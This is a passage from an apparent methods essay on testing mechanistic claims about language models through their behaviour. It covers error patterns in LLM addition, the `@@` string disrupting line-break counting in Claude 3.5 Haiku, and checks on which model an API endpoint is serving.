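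The researchers therefore created images that two networks confidently place in different classes. For networks A and B and the digits 7 and 3, they scored each image by the smallest of four probabilities: A's probability that a 7 is present, A's probability that a 3 is absent, B's probability that a 3 is present, and B's probability that a 7 is absent. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise this score, aiming for at least 0.75. If people's judgments followed A's probabilities, asking whether such an image contains a 7 would provide at least 0.55 nats against B, and six images would usually be enough for a likelihood ratio of 20.

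Thirty people rated 720 of these images, 20 for each pair among nine networks, along with 100 ordinary ones. Networks trained only to attach labels to images often labeled as digits pictures that looked like nothing to a person. When two such networks disagreed, people tended to agree with neither, so the images were evidence against both. No network fully explained people's judgments. The best predictor for digits was a network that models what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best explains the image. For small photographs of objects, a hybrid of the two approaches did best.

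Ideally, Golan and colleagues would have chosen each image by how much it should reduce uncertainty about which network was right, which is close to the calculation above. They used the simpler score because the ideal one would have required strong assumptions. Their method also needs rivals that a computer can run. Networks already meet this requirement, but someone would have to turn a claim like "the model carries digits" into a program first. If two rivals agree on every input, the search can't find one that distinguishes them.

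### Serial and parallel search

Psychologists once asked whether people search through several items one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel). Searching more items often takes longer, and both rivals can predict this, because a parallel searcher with limited capacity also slows down as items are added. Suppose a serial searcher finishes v items per second on average, so n items take n/v seconds. A parallel searcher that divides the same capacity among all unfinished items also finishes v items per second in total, so it takes the same time.

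Townsend (1990) argued in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that the two kinds of processing can look alike but can still be told apart. The 1966 experiment on remembered digits that Buller cites is ambiguous in this way, because a parallel search could have produced similar response times. Newer work has the same problem. Scharff, Palmer and Moore found that people categorize words with a nearly fixed capacity, which fits both serial processing and fixed-capacity parallel processing.

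The way out was a factorial design, which crosses two difficulties. Nozawa and Townsend (1996), in *Spatio-temporal properties of elementary perception*, used this approach to compare serial, parallel and coactive theories (in coactive processing, signals from both items combine before the decision). Suppose someone has to process two spots of light, and dimming a spot raises its processing time from 300 to 400 milliseconds. The experimenter dims neither, one or both, and calculates the contrast

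time with both dim − time with only the first dim − time with only the second dim + time with neither dim.

| How the person processes the spots | Neither dim | One dim | Both dim | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 600 | 700 | 800 | 0 |
| Both at once, waiting for the slower | 300 | 400 | 400 | −100 |
| Both at once, stopping at the faster | 300 | 300 | 400 | +100 |

The times are invented, but any other times would give the same signs, as long as dimming one spot slows only the processing of that spot. The experimenter has to defend this auxiliary assumption. Coactive processing also gives a positive contrast, so distinguishing it from the last row requires the full distribution of response times, not just averages.

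Researchers who test language models can learn from this design. Making two parts of a task harder separately can show how the parts fit together, while making the task harder overall tends to hurt performance whatever the mechanism.

### Four accounts of addition

Addition is a good task for finding such inputs, because researchers have proposed several mechanisms for it and anyone can generate the questions. Language models write a sum from left to right, even though each digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right. To get the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model has to account for the carry from 7 + 5, which makes the tens column carry too.

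The schoolbook account is that the network adds column by column and carries. A network that does this perfectly makes no errors, so the account predicts an error pattern only if we also assume how the network goes wrong. The simplest assumption is that it occasionally drops a carry and is equally likely to drop any of them. Errors should then become more common in longer sums, and the wrong digit should be too small by one.

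In Lindsey and colleagues' account, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate of size with a separately computed last digit. For 36 + 59, the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, so the model answers 95. If the estimate is off by more than about five, the model should choose another number that ends in 5 and be wrong by exactly 10.

If the correct sum is 95, an answer of 85 could come from a network that estimates size or from one that adds by columns and drops a carry. An answer of 105 is more informative, because an estimate can be too high as easily as too low, but adding two digits never carries more than one. Sums without a carry, such as 32 + 54, also help separate the two. A network that estimates size should sometimes answer 76 or 96, while a network that adds by columns has no carry to drop.

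Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that Llama3-8B and three other open models do arithmetic without a general procedure or memorized answers. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. The circuit they identified accounted for 96 percent of the model's arithmetic performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough, and they could assign 91 percent of these neurons to a recognizable heuristic.

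If a model adds using a collection of heuristics, its errors should cluster on sums where few heuristics apply or where they support different answers. Its wrong answers should also be partly right, for example in rough size or in whether the number is even. But an outsider can't tell from this account which sums the model should get wrong. Researchers with the weights can disable the neurons for one heuristic and check whether accuracy falls most on the sums it covers, as Nikankin and colleagues did. Without a list of heuristics, almost any scatter of errors would fit the account, so finding one supports it only weakly.

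Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed a more specific rule: the model looks only one column ahead when it decides whether to add a carry. Let t be the sum of the digits in that next column and c the largest carry that could enter it, which is 1 when there are two numbers. The rule picks at random between

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c)/10⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, both expressions equal 1, and the first digit comes out right. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, the expressions equal 0 and 1, and the model has to guess.

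| Account | Sums that should go wrong | What the wrong answers should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition with dropped carries | Any sum with a carry, and long sums most | A digit too small by one |
| Size estimate plus last digit | Sums whose size the model misjudges, with or without carries | Too large or too small by 10, with the last digit right |
| Collection of heuristics | Patches of numbers that the heuristics cover badly | Right in some respects, such as size or evenness |
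| One-digit lookahead | Half of those where the next column's digits sum to 9 | A digit too large or too small by one |

### Lookahead in Mistral, Gemma and Llama

Baeumel and colleagues first compared their rule with overall accuracy. They predicted that a model would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4 percent of the time, because the rule can fail at only one of the 19 possible column sums. Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, scored 97.1 percent, or 98.0 percent with a worked example in the prompt. Mistral-7B, another open model, scored 94.6 and 97.5 percent.

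The match is less impressive than it looks. The 19 possible sums are not equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9, so the rule predicts 95 percent accuracy on random digits. Three of the four figures are at least two points higher than that, and chance would move an accuracy near 95 percent by only about 0.3 points on 5,000 sums. Many mechanisms could also be right 95 to 98 percent of the time.

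The researchers also found that accuracy fell as more numbers were added at once. The rule predicts this, because with k numbers and random digits, (k − 1)/10 of cases are ambiguous. But nearly every account predicts some decline, so the result mainly tests the rule's prediction of how steep the decline is.

Their better test independently varied what the tens digits add up to and whether the units produce a carry. They wrote 100 sums of each kind and recorded how often each model got the first digit right.

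| Kind of sum | Example | Lookahead rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not sum to 9 | 231 + 124 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

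The errors occur where the rule predicts. The last row is especially hard to explain by column addition with dropped carries, because those sums have no carry to drop. But the rule gets the size of the effect wrong, because both models do clearly better than a coin toss. Mistral's 71 correct answers out of 100 favor a success rate of 0.71 over 0.50 by about 9,000 to 1. No other success rate would give a larger ratio, since 0.71 comes from the data, but this is still strong evidence against the strict version of the rule.

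Baeumel and colleagues ran the models at a low temperature so that each sum would get a consistent answer. The random choice in the rule must therefore vary between sums, not between repetitions of the same sum, so asking for 147 + 255 a hundred times wouldn't have tested the rule.

They also trained simple classifiers to read the digits of the answer from Mistral's and Gemma's internal activity just before the models wrote the first digit. The classifiers identified the last digit less than 24 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. The models seem to have a little information about the last digit at that point, which might be why they did better than a coin toss.

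### A carry estimate with noise

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that predicts partial success of this kind. They propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the columns to the right have digit sums r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the quantity, which they call the carry potential, is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

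For the first digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the correct carry is 1. The model's estimate has random noise with standard deviation σ, which can push it across a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the probability of an error is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ).

The researchers tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers with Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. Most errors were off by one. Errors were most common where Φ was close to a whole number and rarest about halfway between whole numbers. The best fit, with σ at about 0.05, explained 80 percent of the variation in the error rate. Because the researchers chose σ to fit the curve, the position of the peaks supports the account better than their width does. They also pushed the model's internal activity toward a higher or lower carry, and the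 answer changed more easily when it was already close to the boundary.

We can also test this account on Mistral and Gemma, which it was not designed to explain. With a noise level σ of 0.05 and random units digits, it predicts a success rate of about 0.69 when the tens sum to 9 and the units carry, and about 0.76 when they don't carry. All four measured rates are closer to these predictions than to 0.50. The account fits slightly less well on sums with a carry from the tens, where it predicts about three errors in a hundred because some tens digits sum to exactly 10. Mistral made no errors on these sums and Gemma made one. The noise level comes from another model and a harder task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

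The two accounts disagree much more about particular sums. In 240 + 150, the tens sum to 9 and the units to 0, so Φ is 0.90. The lookahead rule predicts an error half the time, whereas the noisy estimate predicts one about 2 percent of the time. In 245 + 154, the units also sum to 9, so Φ is 0.99 and the predicted error rates are 50 and 42 percent, respectively. If the noisy estimate is correct, a tester needs about 6 sums like the first to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 on average, but about 238 like the second. Models may treat round numbers differently, so she should also include pairs whose units sum to 1 or 18, for which the noisy estimate still predicts an error rate of only 4 to 5 percent.

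Wen and colleagues suggest another test. They found that the model's internal states for the digits 0 and 9 are far apart, and argue that this makes the model unlikely to confuse them. But a network that drops a carry should be as likely to turn a 0 into a 9 as a 4 into a 3.

The pattern may not extend beyond addition. *Close enough?* (2026) studied two small Qwen3.5 models on multiplication, where the carry potential can reach 17 even for two-digit numbers. Accuracy generally fell as the carries grew, but errors in the lower columns, especially the tens, differed in form from the off-by-one errors in addition.

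### Errors in sums of up to 100 digits

All these models are small and open. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for only the answer. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

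Two kinds of error were common. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one had been shifted sideways by a few places. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about 0.002 percent of the time. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is too large by one when the column to its right totals 9, or too small by one when that column totals 10.

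| Model | Share of errors that were misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, which is evidence against the hypothesis that it adds column by column and drops carries at random. With random digits, only about a fifth of the columns that produce a carry have a total of exactly 10, so about a fifth of the randomly dropped carries should occur in those columns. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors were far more common than other carrying errors.

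Errors on close carries fit the noisy estimate very well. The column totals include any incoming carry, so for two numbers a total of 9 means that Φ lies between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 means that it lies between 1 and 1.1. The lookahead rule explains only some of these errors. It predicts errors when the digits themselves sum to 9, which happens in slightly more than half of close carries, but not when they sum to 10 with no incoming carry. The published counts combine these cases. Anyone with the models' answers could separate them and test the two accounts against each other without querying the models again.

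Bie and colleagues also tested whether a model errs independently at each close carry. If it does, with probability p each time, it should get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. On sums with exactly 15 close carries, the position of the first error roughly followed this pattern, most closely for Gemma 3 27B, though several models did better than expected at the last close carry. A long sum therefore gives a tester as much evidence as several short ones, because it contains many nearly independent trials up to the first error.

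Most of the errors GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made were misaligned digits, which none of the accounts of carrying predicts. The misalignment probably arises when the model reads the numbers, before it adds them. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left. A tester who looked only at accuracy might have blamed these errors on the addition mechanism.

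### Why errors usually reveal more than accuracy

Accuracy puts all wrong answers into one category. Merging outputs can never increase the divergence between two accounts, and it usually reduces it.

For example, suppose two accounts both predict that a model will be right 90 percent of the time. Its accuracy can't help to decide between them, however many sums the tester tries. Now suppose that one account expects 90 percent of the errors to be off by one in a single digit and the other expects only 10 percent. The divergence is

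0.09 × ln(0.09/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.09) = 0.18 nats per query,

so about 17 queries are enough for a ratio of 20 on average, even though fewer than two of them will produce an error.

The advantage disappears if the accounts predict the same kinds of error, or if the tester sorts the errors into categories only after seeing them. It also shrinks as errors become rarer. If both accounts predicted 99.9 percent accuracy, the same difference in errors would provide 0.0018 nats per query, and the tester would need about 1,700 queries.

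### Testing a model that makes almost no errors

A lack of errors is evidence against accounts that predict errors. Suppose a model correctly answers 20 different addition problems whose tens digits add up to 9. Under the strict lookahead rule, the probability of this is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. But the result doesn't change the relative odds of two accounts that both predict correct answers.

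The tester can then look for inputs on which one of the rivals should begin to fail. Llama-3-8B made almost no errors on any of Baeumel and colleagues' three-digit sums, probably because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token and so must work out all the digits together. They then tested six-digit numbers, which take two tokens. The model still did well when a carry came from the column immediately after the first token. When the carry started one column further to the right and passed through that column, accuracy fell sharply on the digit it should have changed. This supports a one-digit lookahead between tokens, though evidently not within them. Long runs of columns that sum to 9 are a natural choice for testing stronger models, but a model may not add very long numbers the way it adds short ones.

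If the API returns token probabilities, correct answers can be informative too. Suppose a model always writes the right digit but gives the next lower digit a probability of 3 percent on some sums and 0.01 percent on others. The noisy-estimate account predicts that this probability will rise as Φ approaches a whole number from above, whereas the exact-carry account does not predict this pattern.

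A mechanism can also have consequences for other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting the result to a month. The model apparently uses the same 28 neurons for several tasks of this kind. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, explains that the network finds the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers in parallel. It also notes that the causal evidence is incomplete, because the researchers had to amplify the relevant activity to many times its natural level.

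An outsider could compare questions about four months after August with questions about sixteen months after August. Both answers are December, so a network that counted around a twelve-month circle would treat the questions alike. If the network adds first, it gets 12 in one case and 24 in the other, and its mistakes should depend on the size of the sum. People write "sixteen months after" much less often than "four months after", so the outsider would need pairs of questions with equally common wording before attributing a difference to the addition.

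## A worked case: line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, source code and scanned books often have a fixed line width, so continuing such a text requires knowing whether the next word fits on the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku can do this, although it receives text only as a series of token numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) described the mechanism and used their description to find a pair of characters that makes the model get line breaks wrong. They work at Anthropic, so they could examine the model's weights.

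### From counting characters to breaking the line

In the paper's main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and stops partway through a line, after the 42 characters "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the element were number 50, the word would be "tin", which fits. Nothing in the text states the limit. The two earlier lines have 49 and 47 characters, and adding the next word to the first would have brought it to 53, so a careful reader could infer only that the limit is between 49 and 52. The model gave a newline a probability of 0.79.

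According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model starts by counting the characters since the last newline. Several attention heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate of this count. A head attends to the newline for the first s tokens after it, then spreads its attention over as many as r recent tokens. A token has about four characters on average, so the head's estimate is about 4s characters while it attends to the newline and about 4(s + r) afterward, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. For one head, s is about four, so its first estimate is about 16 characters. Other heads switch at other distances, and the sum of the heads' outputs is much more precise than any single estimate. Five heads in the first layer explain 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97 percent.

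The network represents the count as a position along a curve, which lies almost entirely in six of the network's many dimensions. (The "manifolds" in the paper's title are curves like this one.) When the researchers ablated these six dimensions, the model got much worse at predicting newlines but hardly worse at predicting anything else. By overwriting the count in the aluminum example, they could change whether the model broke the line.

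At each newline, the network also records the length of the finished line. Other heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. Each boundary head attends strongly to the previous newline when the count is a certain distance below the width. One of these heads responds about equally with 5 and with 17 characters left, so distinguishing these cases takes about three heads tuned to different distances.

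Finally, the model compares the number of characters left with the length of the most likely next word. It represents them in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When the researchers used such a boundary to predict newlines in real text, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They did not work out how the model combines the widths of earlier lines. It might use the longest line, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

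### Two characters that disturb the count

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a way to fool the model by examining what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the previous newline. In diffs, which list the changes between two versions of code, these heads sometimes attended to the string `@@` instead. Diffs use `@@` as a delimiter, so it could make sense to start counting there.

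The researchers then put `@@` into the aluminum example, where it has no meaning, and kept the line length the same. This disrupted the newline prediction, and the heads now attended to `@@` as well as to the previous newline.

To test whether any strange pair of characters would have done this, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings in the same place, half of them a repeated character. Most had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the most likely next token. Repeated characters were not clearly more disruptive than mixed ones. A few strings had large effects, and most of these appear in code or serve as delimiters: `>>`, `}}`, `;|`, `||`, `@@`, two backticks, and a backtick with a comma. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

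The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter. Inserting `@@` into one of them changed the model's answer, regardless of the order of the options. But if the text after `@@` was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option. The model apparently judged the length of the marked text by the part after `@@`.

### What the researchers knew beforehand

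The researchers developed the mechanism claim by studying ordinary wrapped prose. They chose `@@` because they had seen it attract the heads in diffs, but they didn't need to know its effect on prose to construct the claim, so the disruption is use-novel. They also made a prediction about the network's internals. After finding one boundary head, they reasoned that there must be others with different offsets, and there were.

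The prediction about `@@` was less risky than it could have been, because the paper doesn't say whether a newline should become more or less likely. It describes the heads' distraction as predicted, but presents the effect on the output as an open question. The mechanism is compatible with either direction, so it predicts only that the output will change. If the model restarts its count of the current line at `@@`, the line seems shorter and a newline should become less likely. If it measures an earlier line from `@@` instead, that line seems narrow, perhaps 20 characters wide, and the current line is already well past the limit. A newline might then become more likely. It might also become less likely, because boundary heads respond when the count is slightly below the width, and here the count is already above it.

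The researchers don't say how many strings or prompts they tried before settling on this example, so readers can't fully rule out selection. The 180 controls help by giving a rough estimate of how often a random string would work. The paper names seven strings with large effects, or about 4 percent if the list is complete and all seven were among the 180. A string picked at random would have had about that chance of success, so looking at the heads first seems to have been a good way to choose. But a researcher who knew nothing about the heads and guessed that code symbols would cause trouble would also have had better odds than random. How much better depends on how many of the 180 strings were code symbols, which the paper doesn't report.

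The comparison questions extend the test to a different task. The original prediction, at least as published, did not include the dependence on the text after `@@`. The result can still support the claim, because the claim already existed and nobody adjusted it to fit.

### Four rivals and three results

The claim, leaving out which heads are involved, is that the model measures a text from a starting point, normally a newline, and that `@@` can replace the newline.

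One rival explanation is that any odd string disturbs the model. Another is that code symbols make the model predict code, where writers don't normally wrap lines at a fixed width. A newline would then become less likely even though the model had counted correctly.

A less obvious rival explanation is that the model treats `@@` as a division between two items. It would then measure the length of only the words after `@@`, because it had misparsed the text. The counting itself would work normally on whatever the model treated as the line.

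Research on another model makes this rival more plausible. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts with two random strings of the same length, each enclosed in backticks, followed by another string. The model predicted that the last string would end at the same length as the others. When they replaced the model's activity at the closing backticks with activity from prompts with shorter strings, it predicted an end at about the shorter length. Llama evidently stores the length of an item at the delimiter that closes it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar, a misplaced delimiter could affect how it divides a text as well as where it starts counting.

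The table gives illustrative likelihoods for the three main behavioral results, together with each rival's share of the probability that the claim is false. The prior of 0.30 is for someone who ignores the internal evidence.

| Mechanism | Share | `@@` disrupts the newline | Few controls have large effects, mostly code-like ones | Answer depends on the text after `@@` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: counting restarts at `@@` | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
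| Any odd string disturbs the model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Code symbols make it expect code | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| `@@` divides the text into two items | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Catch-all | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood ratio for the claim | | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Probability of the claim afterwards | | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Each ratio uses the rivals' shares updated on the results to its left, and assumes that the results are independent under each mechanism.

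On its own, the disruption by `@@` is weak evidence, because every mechanism on the list makes it fairly likely. The controls count heavily against the odd-string rival, which implies that most of the 180 strings should have been about as disruptive as `@@`. But they barely separate the claim from the code rival, since we would expect code symbols to be the most disruptive under both.

The dependence on the text after `@@` favors the claim over the code rival by 14 to 1. Expecting code might make the model worse at comparing lengths, but it wouldn't explain why the answer follows the length of one part of the text. The 0.05 may be too low, though, because the paper doesn't say how many comparisons the researchers tried or how often the pattern held, and a few well-chosen examples could show the pattern by luck. If the figure were 0.2 for both the odd-string and the code rival, the ratio for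 this result would fall from 3.0 to 2.3.

The rival explanation that the text was divided into two items explains all three results almost as well as the claim does. The claim's combined ratio against this rival alone is only about 1.9, and after the three results this rival accounts for 71 percent of the rivals' total probability. A tester who hadn't thought of it, and had kept the other rivals' shares in proportion, would have calculated a combined ratio of about 18 instead of 6.6.

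Someone who trusts the researchers' interventions on the count should start with a prior well above 0.30. With a prior of 0.80, the same results would raise the claim's probability to about 0.96. Most of that confidence would come from the laboratory's internal evidence, which no outsider has checked on this model.

The link the paper reports between distraction and disruption is also a correlation, so it does not settle whether one causes the other. Code symbols might distract the heads and separately lead the model to predict code. Researchers could test this by leaving `@@` in the text and forcing the heads to attend to the newline as usual. If the newline prediction recovered, the distraction would be the cause. The paper does not report this experiment.

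### What an outsider could repeat

| Result | What a tester needs |
|---|---|
| `@@` disrupts the newline prediction | Token probabilities, or many text samples |
| Most of the 180 controls have moderate effects | The same, with far more queries |
| `@@` changes which text the model calls shorter | Text |
| The answer depends on the text after `@@` | Text |
| Counting heads attend to `@@` | Internals |
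| Distraction and disruption go together | Internals |
| Overwriting the count changes the line break | Internals |

If the API returns only text, a tester can estimate the probability of a newline by having the model continue the passage many times at a temperature of 1. If the true probability is 0.79, an estimate from 100 continuations would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop. Doing this for all 180 control strings would take 18,000 queries.

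A chat model may comment on an unfinished passage instead of continuing it, and software around the model may remove a newline at the start of the reply. The tester should first check that the model breaks the line in the original example. If it doesn't, she will learn nothing from inserting `@@`. The comparison questions avoid both problems because the answer is a choice between two options, and they also gave the better evidence.

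She also has to check that the model is still available. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and Anthropic retires older models from its API. If it has been retired, she could try the same questions on a newer Claude model, but she would be testing whether the mechanism is common rather than whether the original claim was true.

### Moving the marker

A better version of the comparison test would vary only the position of `@@`. The tester would show the model a plain 40-character line and a 60-character line containing `@@`, then ask which is shorter. The correct answer is always the plain line. Let t be the number of characters after `@@`.

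If the model counts only from `@@`, it should wrongly choose the marked line when t is well below 40 and answer correctly when t is well above 40. Gurnee and colleagues could read the count from early layers with a typical error of about 5 characters. Suppose the model's own estimates are about that accurate and that its errors on the two lines are independent. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.1 characters, and the chance of a wrong answer is

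Q((t − 40)/7.1),

where Q(z) is again the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. This gives 0.92 when t is 30 and 0.08 when t is 50.

The odd-string and code rivals predict roughly the same error rate in both positions, because the string and the total length stay the same. They don't specify that rate, so the tester can assume the one most favorable to them, which is 0.50 if she uses the two positions equally often. Even then, the expected evidence against them is 0.41 nats per question, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 should take about 7 questions on average. She should use more than that, with a different sentence each time.

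The prediction could fail even if the claim is nearly right, because the distracted heads still gave some attention to the newline. Suppose the model's estimate for the marked line is a weighted average of the text after `@@` and the whole line:

estimated length = wt + 60(1 − w),

where w is the weight on `@@`. If w is 0.5, the marked line will seem to have 45 characters when t is 30, and the model will usually answer correctly after all.

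The tester can deal with this by using some of her questions to set w. She varies t and finds the point t₁ where the model chooses each line half the time, which happens when the estimated length is 40. She then replaces the plain line with one of 50 characters. The formula implies that the new point of indifference will be

t₂ = (60 + t₁)/2.

If t₁ is 20, for example, t₂ should be 40. She has nothing left to adjust, so a match would support the claim much more than showing again that `@@` changes the answer. But the weighted average is an assumption, and a clear miss could mean that the heads combine their estimates in some other way.

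This design may also distinguish the claim from the rival claim that `@@` divides the text into two items. If the model judges only the later item, the points of indifference should be 40 and 50. Values such as 20 and 40 would count against that rival. If the results are close to 40 and 50, the tester can ask a different question about the same lines, such as what the first word of the marked line is. A model that has only miscounted should nearly always answer correctly, while one that has misread the structure should sometimes give the word after `@@`. For example, if the claim predicts 97 percent correct answers and the rival predicts 70 percent, about 12 questions would give a likelihood ratio of 20 on average.

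### Line breaking in open models

Several groups have looked for the counting mechanism in open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often models predicted a newline where one belonged. Gemma-2-9B did so 77.9 percent of the time and Pythia-410m 63.8 percent, while no GPT-2 model exceeded 20 percent. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the largest GPT-2 model is bigger than Pythia-410m. In most of the stronger models, the count could be read from internal activity and again lay along a curve. But it was never clearest in the first two layers, whereas Gurnee and colleagues could read it almost perfectly after the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Different models may therefore use similar algorithms with different components.

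T-Tech's measurements show only that the count is present. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses it. Ablating the three dimensions that carry most of the count made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while ablating three random dimensions had little or no effect. They also trained the model to bring its internal count closer to an ideal curve, without training it on where to break lines, and its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters.

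But when Todd and colleagues copied just the improved count into the original model, the average error fell only to 12.9 characters, so the training must have helped in other ways too.

Dunefsky and colleagues found the closest match to the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compare the current position with a target length by aligning two curves, much as the boundary heads do. Two of the three researchers also worked on the original study, so this check is not fully independent.

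These findings make it more plausible that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in the way Gurnee and colleagues describe. They provide less support for the explanation of the `@@` effect, because none of the three studies includes the `@@` test among its main experiments. An open model that breaks lines well, such as Gemma-2-9B, would be a good place to repeat the test. Researchers could insert `@@`, check whether the newline prediction fails, and then restore the heads' normal attention to see whether the prediction recovers.

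## When a test through an API deserves weight

Someone who repeats the `@@` experiment through an API has to assume that Claude 3.5 Haiku receives her text and that its reply comes back unaltered. She can't see whether either is true. The provider may have updated the model since the claim appeared, or may send some requests to another model when the usual one is busy. It may add a hidden prompt before hers or filter the reply. It may also withhold token probabilities, or retire the model before anyone can repeat her test.

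*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers change models, often without notice, to make them safer, save money or suit new infrastructure. Users have no guarantee that an API endpoint will keep serving the same model.

### What doubt about the endpoint costs

Let q be the probability that the endpoint is not the model in question. Whatever answers instead gives the predicted result with some probability s, which is the same whether the claim is true or false, because the claim is about another model. The likelihood ratio becomes

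[(1 − q) × P(E | M) + q × s] / [(1 − q) × P(E | ¬M) + q × s].

Suppose the result has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, and s is 0.5. If the tester is certain of the endpoint (q = 0), the likelihood ratio is 18. If q is 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.86/0.095, or about 9.

| q | Ratio if the prediction succeeds | Ratio if it fails | Probability of M after a success, starting from 0.20 |
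|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Doubt about the assumptions that link a mechanism to behavior affected only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, so it mainly made a claim harder to refute. Doubt about the endpoint also raises the denominator, because another model might produce the predicted result even if the claim is false. In this example, a q of 0.1 weakens the evidence from a success by 3.0 decibans and the evidence from a failure by only 1.7.

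How far the ratio falls also depends on s. At q = 0.1, it falls to 6.7 if nearly any model would give the predicted result (s = 0.9), but stays at about 16 if few other models would (s = 0.05). The tester can estimate s by running the same test on the provider's other models, which are the most likely substitutes. If they all give the predicted result, the prediction is a poor one to test through an API.

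A tester has to decide whether q, the chance that another model answered, applies to each request or to the whole session. Suppose three different questions all give the predicted result. If each request separately had a one-in-ten chance of going to another model, the three likelihood ratios multiply to about 740. But if there was a one-in-ten chance that a single wrong model answered all three, the combined ratio is only about 53.

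### Checking which model answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check an endpoint from its text alone. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference, such as a copy of an open model on her own computer, and collects several replies to each prompt. She then measures how similar the replies are, by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If s(P, Q) is the average similarity between a reference reply and an endpoint reply, and s(P, P) and s(Q, Q) are the averages within each group, the distance between the two sources is

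s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 × s(P, Q).

This should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model. She can find out how far from zero it could be by chance by shuffling the replies between the groups many times and recalculating it each time. Repeated prompts are useful here, although she learned little from them about rival mechanisms, because she is now testing how the model's replies to a prompt vary.

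Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered themselves, mostly by quantizing them (storing the weights less precisely to save money) or watermarking their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time, while wrongly flagging an unaltered model 5 percent of the time. It detected the mildest form of quantization much less often. It detected nearly every swap between different models, except some within the Llama family.

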